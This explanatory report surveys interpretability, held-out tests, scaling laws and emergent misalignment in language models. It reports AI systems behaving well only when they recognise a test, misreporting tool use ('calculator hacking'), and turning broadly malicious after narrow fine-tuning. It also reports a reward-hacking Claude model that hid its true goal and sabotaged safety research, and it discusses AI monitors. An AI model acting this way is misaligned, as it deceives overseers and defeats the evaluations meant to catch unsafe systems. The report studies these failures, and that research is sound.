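On 1 December 2025, the team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, citing rapid progress in AI and the successes and failures of interpretability research so far. Near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach, but very incomplete understanding had already been useful for safety. The team also thought researchers could easily fool themselves about their progress, so it would now measure its work against practical tasks with clear results.

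Its main example came from Anthropic, which found before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%. But the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing to behave most ethically during them. When researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a complete account of the model to do this. According to the summary of Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

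Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that researchers who need results within ten years are unlikely to make discoveries like theirs. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The team does not rule out that the more ambitious work could succeed with more time and investment.

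Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components, but now prioritises work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has been more successful. Anthropic already uses monitors based on this approach, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

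The other reasons concern the models themselves. Some have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading their output. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models.

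Anthropic's team still lists the "basic science of model cognition and generalization" among its research directions, and Lindsey wants interpretability to help predict how training will shape a model's alignment. Predicting this requires knowing how changes in training affect behaviour, which a description of one finished model cannot provide by itself.

### Are networks easier to read than they seem?

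In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, had helped to find the original examples. If the essay is right, most neurons have understandable functions, and researchers can study them without first training a sparse autoencoder.

On this account, a neuron that seems to have several unrelated jobs usually started with one, and the others developed from it. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the pair "iy". The neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

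The best evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. When researchers first studied it, they found almost none of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, but kept the same training data and model size. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly understandable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, while the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. If superposition were caused simply by a shortage of neurons, the smaller versions should have mixed unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

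The evidence for language models is more tentative. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata says the exact percentages depend on how strongly a neuron must respond for a case to count, and on what counts as one job. In a project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, researchers could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons they studied, even by the most generous measure. The two projects' figures are not directly comparable because their models, tools and criteria differ.

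In a second Goodfire post, Testingthewaters reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model raised the loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that a fairly small number of strong activations account for most of the model's performance on any given input, though the weaker ones may still matter for unusual inputs.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and others doubt its larger claims. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, considers it highly speculative that clean neurons could supply most of what interpretability needs. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, has put the share of the best models' internal processes that anyone understands at under 0.01%.

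Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because knowing what a neuron responds to is only the first step in explaining a network. In the addition network, a single frequency accounted for most of the activity in each of 433 of the 512 neurons, but the researchers still had to work out how the neurons' outputs combined to give an answer. A language model has far more neurons, and different groups of them matter for different prompts. Cleaner neurons would make this work easier to start and perhaps possible to automate, but Goodfire has not yet explained how a large model produces its behaviour as a whole.

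### Explaining a network after training and predicting it beforehand

Researchers can read a mechanism only after training has produced it. Nanda's group could see the addition algorithm forming at pass 2,000 because they already knew which five frequencies the finished network used. They acknowledge they had no general way to predict when the test accuracy would jump. A developer could not have used their measures before training to predict whether the network would generalise, or how long it would take.

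In principle, a complete explanation of a trained network's mechanism could replace a predictive theory for deciding whether the network is reliable enough to use. It could tell the owner of a cow classifier how the classifier will behave on photos taken at a beach, even if nobody had predicted the mechanism. Researchers currently have such complete explanations only for small networks that do simple tasks. A partial explanation of a large model can reveal that it relies on grass to recognise cows, but cannot rule out every other shortcut.

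Reading the learned mechanism is a poorer substitute for a predictive theory when developers want to choose the data and training settings that will produce a dependable model. A predictive theory would let them reject a bad design before building it. Without one, they could train many versions and inspect each, but this would be very expensive for the largest models, and some dangerous behaviour might appear during training.

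Reading learned mechanisms can still help theorists develop a theory of generalisation. After researchers found the algorithm that a network had learned for addition, others proved that it maximises the margin, which is the difference between the score of the correct answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong one. If training generally favours large margins, this helps explain why the network learned the algorithm. But different settings can produce different mechanisms for the same addition task, so the theorem alone does not predict which one a particular training run will find.

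## What engineers use instead: held-out tests and scaling laws

Developers rely mainly on two tools that need no theory of how networks work. Held-out tests estimate the error of a finished model, and scaling laws forecast a model's loss before it is trained. Both are accurate for averages, but they are weaker guides to rare failures, individual abilities, and the behaviour of a model that can recognise a test.

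### Measuring error without a theory

A held-out test treats the network as a sealed box that gets each photograph right or wrong. If the photographs are random draws from the population, and the network is fixed before the test, the number of mistakes behaves like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. The bias of the coin is the population risk, R. Hoeffding's inequality, which also underlies the description-length bounds, then limits how far R can be from the measured error, R_test. With probability at least 1 − δ,

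|R − R_test| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For n = 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0136, so the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the population risk. The textbook figure of one percentage point for the same n comes from the bell-curve approximation, which is tighter but not strictly guaranteed. The formula doesn't depend on the network, so the bound is the same whether the network has ten parameters or a trillion, and whether it recognises cows by their shape or by the grass.

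The guarantee depends instead on how the engineer collects the photographs and uses the test. The photographs must come from the same distribution as those the classifier will process in use. But Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, told Communications of the ACM that real-world datasets are not samples from one well-defined population.

The photographs also have to be independent. If the 10,000 photographs are frames from 100 videos, and the classifier gets either all or none of the frames in a video right, the engineer effectively has only 100 examples, and the margin grows from 1.4 to 13.6 points.

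Finally, nobody may use the test to build the classifier. If an engineer tests 1,000 finished classifiers and keeps the best, its score may be partly luck, as with the million people guessing coin tosses. The margin that covers all 1,000 at once is 2.3 points, which is still useful. But that calculation assumes that all the candidates existed before anyone saw a score. It no longer applies if developers keep adjusting a model in response to its test results, or if the test questions leak into the training data.

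Even a valid estimate is an average, so it can hide failures on a small group. Dziugaite gave the example of a face-recognition system that seems to generalise well but does badly on dark-skinned people, because the data contain few of them. If a group makes up 1% of the test set, a classifier that fails on every member of it loses only one percentage point of accuracy. The engineer can score the group separately, but with 100 examples the margin is again 13.6 points.

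### Failures too rare to find

Suppose a model makes no serious mistake in 10,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. With 95% confidence, an engineer can therefore rule out only failure rates above roughly 3 in 10,000, so the model could still fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a billion uses |
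|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |

The limit is always about 3/n, so ruling out failures ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials. A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 may be acceptable for wrong answers about cows, but probably not for an agent that can delete a company's records. The tests needed to show a much lower rate would be about as large as the deployment itself.

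This limit is statistical, so cleverer analysis of the same 10,000 results cannot remove it. To justify a stronger claim, the engineer needs another kind of information, such as an understanding of the network's mechanism, which researchers gained for the addition network.

### Forecasting the loss of a larger model

In its simplest form, a scaling law relates a model's loss, L, to the computing power used to train it, C:

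L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term is the loss that more computing power can remove, and it shrinks by the same factor each time C grows tenfold. Developers train a series of small models, measure their loss on held-out text, and choose the values of E, A and α that fit the measurements best.

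Suppose training runs that use 1, 10 and 100 units of computing reach losses of 3.50, 3.00 and 2.60. The loss falls by 0.50 and then by 0.40, so each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the removable part of the loss by 0.8, which makes α about 0.097. The first drop of 0.50 was therefore a fifth of the removable part, which started at 2.50, so E is 1.00. The middle column of the table extends this curve to larger runs. The last column repeats the calculation with a loss of 2.62 for the third run instead of 2.60.

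| Units of computing | Forecast loss | Forecast if the third run had reached 2.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.28 | 2.33 |
| 10,000 | 2.02 | 2.11 |
| 100,000 | 1.82 | 1.94 |

A difference of 0.02 in one small run changes the forecast for a run a thousand times larger by about 0.13. Developers reduce this problem by fitting the curve to many runs and tuning each one carefully, because a badly chosen learning rate at one size would bend the curve.

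A more detailed formula has separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Jordan Hoffmann and others at DeepMind published the best-known version in 2022, based on more than 400 training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Developers can use the formula to decide how to spend a fixed budget, because training cost is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.99. For one with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which costs only slightly more to train, it gives 1.94. DeepMind had already trained the larger model, Gopher. It then trained the smaller one, Chinchilla, which did better on a wide range of tasks and was cheaper to run. Simon and colleagues count such guidance among the practical benefits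 that theory has begun to bring, although the laws are empirical and nobody can yet derive their exponents.

Forecasts of the loss can be accurate over a huge range of computing power. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. A company can therefore know roughly what average loss it will get before it pays for an expensive training run. But the forecast is of a held-out score, so it has all the limits of such a score, and it holds only for text like the text used to fit the curve and for models trained in the same way.

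### From loss to abilities

Customers want a language model to write working code or summarise a contract, but its loss is an average over every token in a large collection of text, and most of those tokens have little to do with any particular ability. A model could become much better at arithmetic with almost no effect on that average. Two models with the same loss can also differ greatly on unfamiliar prompts, as Reizinger's experiments showed.

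Even when an ability depends smoothly on the loss, success at a task may not. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, and a model's errors are independent. If the model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it completes the task 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. Someone who measured only completed tasks would see a weak model suddenly become a strong one. Someone who knew the number of steps and how the errors were related could predict the jump, but nobody knows these things for most real tasks.

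Akshita Bhagia, Jiacheng Liu and others at the Allen Institute for AI trained a set of small models to forecast how accurate two larger ones, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, would be on specific tasks. Training the small models took about 1% of the compute used for the larger ones. The researchers used the small models to forecast the larger models' loss on each task, then used that loss to forecast accuracy. The forecasts were within two percentage points of the larger models' actual accuracy on four multiple-choice tasks, but were off by an average of about seven points on four others.

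A broader review in 2025 by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho was less encouraging. They re-examined published data on how performance at specific tasks changes with scale, and found that it improved predictably in only 39% of cases. In the rest, it got worse, jumped abruptly, or followed no clear trend. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could also alter the trend completely.

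So a developer can often forecast the average loss of a much larger model, and sometimes its score on a familiar test, but has no dependable way to list what the model will be able to do. This matters more for safety than for sales, because a developer can start selling a useful ability after discovering it, while precautions against a dangerous one have to be ready before the model is.

### Right once and right every time

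A test score also doesn't show how a model's failures are distributed. A model that scores 97% might fail the same 3% of questions every time, or it might fail each question 3% of the time. If each question is asked four times, the first model answers 97% of the questions correctly on every try, while the second does so for only about 89%.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this difference with 544 questions that most people find easy. Some ask how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, or for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants that change details such as the names or the layout but test the same skill. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, put each question to 18 models six times.

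The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter measure was the chance of getting all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in all. On that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. The stricter measure also widened the gaps between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families.

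If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get every answer right in only about 61% of families. The five leaders did much better because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions that it got right on some tries but not others.

The pattern of failures within families is more troubling for anyone who relies on a test. For each of the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families where it failed at all, it failed on just one question and answered the other three correctly all six times. An engineer who tested only one of those three would reasonably conclude that the model could do this kind of task. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. Together, the 18 models answered it wrongly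 in 78 of 108 tries, and gave only 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined.

A single-try score on a held-out test is still a good estimate of the model's average error on questions from the same source. But it is not evidence that the model has a skill and will use it whenever it is needed. A company that automates a daily task needs the model to succeed on nearly every version of that task, and the average only loosely indicates whether it will.

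The 86% figure also doesn't estimate how reliable the models are in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. This makes the test harder for models than a random sample of easy questions. People answered 91% of the original questions in the final test correctly, though they tended to get different kinds of question wrong than the models did. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, and a text-only application would avoid most of those.

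One kind of error closely resembles a shortcut. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed the changed detail. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose key condition the researchers had altered. The textbook answer is correct for nearly all riddles in ordinary text, so a held-out sample of that text would hardly reveal the problem.

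### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a photograph in an image test set, a test prompt for a language model often contains signs that it is a test, and recent models are good at noticing them. In a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 on a British institute's findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

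This undermines the assumption that test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution. It also creates a form of underspecification that more tests of the same kind cannot resolve. The rules "behave well" and "behave well when this looks like a test" give the same results on every recognisable test, just as the cow rule and the grass rule do on the farm photographs. A test that the model treats as real use could distinguish them, as a photograph taken at a beach could distinguish the cow rule from the grass rule.

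A model can easily tell conventional tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked it which came from evaluations. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each conventional test they tried, including standard mathematics and programming tests. It mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. Its written reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues in the format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

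Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, and where behaviour does change, studies differ on the direction. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more once researchers suppressed its recognition of tests, which suggests that tests can make a model look safer than it is. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the internal features the researchers suppressed were among those that had become much more prominent during alignment training, so the training meant to improve the model's behaviour may also have made it better at spotting tests.

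A small experiment on newer models suggests the same thing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, so it is only tentative evidence of a change between the two models.

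OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose had a large effect, positive if the stated purpose was correct and negative if it was wrong. The models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose had the largest gaps.

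These results may be compatible. The line peralice added mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which gave the model a good hint about the test's purpose. A model may behave better than usual if it infers the purpose correctly, and worse if it doesn't. If so, engineers have no simple correction to apply, because the test's error depends on what purpose the model infers.

Developers could at least measure how evaluation awareness affects each model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. For three earlier Claude models, the figures were between 32% and 36%. Cheema complains that the report gives almost no estimate of whether this awareness made those choices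 better or worse.

### Repairs that need no theory

The most direct fix is to make the test resemble real use. Researchers at OpenAI took conversations from a model already in use, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of replies containing each kind to forecast how common it would be after release. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones.

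For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results from real use. Across this and two earlier releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while a conventional test built from difficult prompts was right in 7. But the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, partly because many of the rates had hardly changed.

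The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering could reduce. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

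Fresh data also helps. The method's forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent private ones. Kelly's group guarded against stale tests by keeping 432 of its 544 questions private, so that developers can't train on them.

Recent conversations were with an older model, and people may ask a more capable one to do things they never asked of its predecessor, especially if it has new tools. Simulated use, like other tests, can also miss rare failures. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

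Monitoring a model in use examines real inputs, so developers don't have to choose test inputs. Developers typically have one AI model review the actions and written reasoning of another, and a monitor can stop an agent before it does harm. If a model would fail 300,000 times in a billion uses, a monitor that independently caught 99% of the failures would leave 3,000 uncaught.

That sum assumes that the models fail independently. The models in *Humanity's First Exam* often failed on the same question even though different companies had built them, so a second model may overlook the mistakes the first one makes. Monitoring also depends on the failure being visible in time, and AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

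The easiest fix is to add a safety margin by requiring the measured failure rate to be far below the acceptable rate. Suppose a company can tolerate 10 cases of some misbehaviour per 100,000 replies. If its forecasts have been wrong by a factor of up to 21, it could require a forecast below about 0.5 per 100,000 before releasing the model. It could also add margin outside the model, for example by limiting what an agent can change without a person's approval.

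An engineer can set such a margin from past errors without knowing why the forecasts were wrong. This works as long as future errors resemble past ones. A factor of 21 covers the largest forecasting error among 20 kinds of misbehaviour in one release of a chatbot, but there is no statistical guarantee that it would cover the next model, or the same model with access to new tools.

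## When training generalises in ways nobody predicted

A safety margin based on past errors covers only the kinds of failure that somebody has measured. Since early 2025, researchers have found several previously unmeasured kinds that appear after fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model a little further on a small, specialised set of examples. In each case, fine-tuning changed how the model behaved on subjects that weren't in the examples.

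### From insecure code to general malice

The best-known case is emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and gave no warning of it. As the researchers expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks. But it also praised Nazis, said that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice. When the researchers asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, an automated grader judged 20% of its answers misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

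The discovery was an accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The researchers had trained the model for a project on whether language models can describe their own habits. When they asked it to rate the security of its code out of 100, it accurately gave a low score of 15. It then rated its own alignment at 40, so they decided to test its alignment. It refused to give them a napalm recipe, and malicious answers appeared only when they asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored. An engineer who tested only whether the model refused dangerous requests would have judged it safe.

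In control experiments, copies trained on secure code stayed aligned, and so did copies trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responds to the apparent intention behind an answer as well as to its content. A model without the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant also became misaligned, so the effect doesn't depend on that training.

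Before publishing, the team gave researchers who did not know the results a long list of possible experimental outcomes, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans, according to Owain Evans, who leads the research group Truthful AI and worked on the study. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a blog post that collects reactions to the work, reprints his account of the survey.

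The survey is better evidence than anyone's recollection, because people who already know a result tend to think they expected it, and many online commenters said they had expected this one. But Evans calls it "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Respondents also gave degrees of surprise, not probabilities, so nobody can score their answers as forecasts. In a supplement to their paper, Betley and colleagues write that they know of nobody who had predicted this type of behaviour.

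### How strong is the effect?

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. On a larger set that the team had fixed in advance, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time. In a discussion of later work, one commenter put the rate at 5.7%, only slightly above the 5.2% for a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained to comply with harmful requests, a well-known kind of tampering.

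In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced a much stronger effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and 99% were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. The commenter objected that medical advice is much closer to marriage advice than computer code is, so misalignment had not spread very far. Turner and colleagues replied that suggesting someone murder their husband is still a long way from recommending the wrong vitamin.

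Other groups have found the effect less reliable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it occurred consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both from families of very large models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an apparent cure, in which a handful of good examples made a misaligned model behave well again almost at once. Most of this apparent cure depended on a difference in length between the good and bad answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again became susceptible to repeated rounds of misalignment and realignment. These results suggest that emergent misalignment is less inevitable but also harder to foresee, since few engineers would think to check the length of the answers.

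Model size also matters. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code unless the researchers asked for code. A developer who first tried the data on a small model, as developers do when they fit scaling laws, could have missed the problem.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

Insecure code and bad advice look suspicious to an expert, but a model can also pick up a trait from data in which people see only numbers. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to prefer owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a correctly formatted list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than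 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a model with no instruction about owls did not have this effect. Cloud and colleagues call this transfer of traits subliminal learning.

Misalignment spread in the same way. After training on insecure code had made a GPT-4.1 model misaligned, the researchers had it generate numbers. They removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh GPT-4.1 on the rest. About 10% of the new model's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for the controls. The researchers repeated the experiment with worked solutions to school mathematics problems, removing wrong answers and any sign of malice. About 8% of answers were then misaligned, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

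This surprise does have a partial theoretical explanation, which requires the two models to start from the same parameters, θ₀. Suppose the first model, the teacher, takes a small training step Δ_T that makes it like owls more. The second, the student, then learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs. If the student minimises squared error, its first step is approximately

Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

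where η is the step size and J records how much each output on those inputs changes with each parameter. Multiplying the two steps together gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. Unless the two steps are exactly perpendicular, the student's preference for owls also increases, whatever inputs it was trained on.

In a toy example, a network has two parameters, a and b, which both start at zero. Its liking for owls is a + b, while the numbers it writes depend only on a. Training the teacher to like owls raises both parameters to 0.1, so its liking becomes 0.2 and its numbers shift slightly. Training a student to copy only the numbers raises its a to 0.1 and leaves b at zero, so its liking for owls becomes 0.1.

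The theorem fits the experiments well. Traits passed between models with the same starting point but generally not between unrelated ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, and they reportedly share a starting point. But the theorem covers only one small training step, so it does not predict which preferences will pass or how strong they will be after a full training run. In open models, preferences for some animals did not pass, and the researchers don't know why.

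*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that saves computing power by restricting how the parameters can change. The paper's experiments use open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The theorem doesn't depend on LoRA, though the size of the effect in practice may depend on it.

The question matters commercially because companies often train cheaper models on the outputs of better ones and rely on filters to remove anything undesirable. Evans says that at Google DeepMind, one Gemini model's tendency to deny that the year was 2026 passed to another, even though the developers had filtered out examples of it. The two models had different starting points, so Evans thinks the cause was probably subtle clues in the text that the filters missed.

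### Cheating, birds and Wagner

In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic tested whether emergent misalignment could arise in something close to its ordinary training. It trained a Claude model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, some of which the model could score highly on by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also developed bad behaviour unrelated to coding, Evans told 80,000 Hours. In its written reasoning, it described its real goal as getting as much reward as possible, then told the user that its goal was to be helpful and harmless. When the researchers had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

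Anthropic also ran into the problem by accident. The company trains some models to help with any request, however dangerous, so that staff can measure what its systems could do without safeguards. According to Evans, some of these models had malicious tendencies of their own. Staff did not realise this and had been using them to develop new models.

A model can learn bad behaviour from training data that contains none. Betley, Evans and others fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers to harmless personal questions. One answer, for example, named Wagner as a favourite composer. Each answer would suit many people, but together they fit Adolf Hitler. The model began to give its name as Hitler and to express his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the data. They call this weird generalization. In another version, the 90 answers had a distinctive format and made up 3% of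 an otherwise ordinary training set. The model then behaved normally except when a question used that format, so a test without the format would not have revealed the change.

A second example began as an accident. The researchers had trained models to reply with 19th-century bird names that are now rare. After about 200 examples, some models behaved as if they were living in the 19th century. They named the electric telegraph as a recent invention and expressed 19th-century views about women. Other models learned only the bird names, and Evans says the team is still trying to understand why.

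Similarly, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some safety research. The company had measured the change but had not found its exact cause.

### Why a villain may be simpler than one bad habit

A network could in principle learn to write insecure code and change nothing else, but its other behaviour often changes too. The leading explanation is that a language model has already learned from internet text to imitate many kinds of characters, including the helpful assistant, and fine-tuning on insecure code requires a character who would write it. Internet text contains many characters who are malicious in general, but hardly any who secretly betray novice programmers and are otherwise kind and honest, so the generally malicious character is easier to fit. This is a version of the preference for simple solutions in singular learning theory, though nobody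 has measured the learning coefficients of the two characters.

A Bayesian calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the general villain is 1,000 times as probable as the character who is malicious only about code. Both would write the insecure code, so 6,000 examples of it leave the odds at 1,000 to 1. Now add ordinary conversations with good answers, which the narrow character would always give but the general villain would give only 80% of the time. Each conversation multiplies the odds by 0.8, so after 31 of them the two characters are about equally probable, and after 100 the narrow one is about 5 million times as probable. On this account, good data should confine the malice to code instead of removing it.

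The best evidence for personas comes from models' internal activity. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared this activity in OpenAI models before and after fine-tuning and found several features linked to misaligned characters. The strength of one, the "toxic persona" feature, helped predict whether a model would be misaligned. Interpretability teams now favour partial but usable findings like this one. Some models that reason in writing also referred to adopting a "bad boy persona". OpenAI's later *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other features weaken during the same training, and that reactivating some of them makes the model behave well again.

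*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports a direct search for the narrow solution, a version of the model that fits the training data equally well but stays better aligned elsewhere. The researchers fine-tuned one model on one data set with 29 learning schedules and found no such version. This result is consistent with the idea that the narrow solution is hard to reach, but one combination of model and data can't establish it.

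Other results fit the villain explanation less well. If the villain comes from internet text, a model that has read more about well-behaved AI might resist becoming one. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that such text made a model better behaved before fine-tuning but gave it no meaningful protection afterwards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight models and thirteen data sets, shows that models with the same score on Betley's eight questions can misbehave in different ways, so a single all-purpose villain is too simple an explanation.

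The commenter on Turner's work doubts that personas are needed to explain this. In this view, fine-tuning on any example strengthens every related concept in proportion to how closely it is related. Training on sports advice also made models talk more about sport, and nobody treats that as a special phenomenon. Both explanations predict that a trait will spread, but neither yet includes a formula for how far.

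### Telling a model to misbehave

The control experiments suggest a possible remedy. If training on insecure code does little harm when the user has asked for it, a developer who cannot remove bad examples from the training data may be able to change what they imply about the assistant. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example of insecure code during training. When they removed the instruction afterwards, the model rarely misbehaved. Because the instruction already explained the bad behaviour, training changed the assistant's default character less.

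Choosing the instruction is partly trial and error. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions work better if they strongly bring out the unwanted behaviour before training, so developers can compare candidates without training a model on each. But the original model often refuses to follow the instruction. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), researchers wrote ten rewordings of one instruction and kept the one that worked best, which told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

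Anthropic found that inoculation substantially reduced the misalignment that models developed from cheating in its own reinforcement learning. This practical success came within a year of the first report of emergent misalignment, but the remedy is incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested inoculation and several other remedies, first with ordinary questions and then with questions that resembled the bad training data in some way. One data set consisted of recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. The resulting model gave sensible answers about how to make money quickly, but sometimes recommended crime when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

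| Remedy | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
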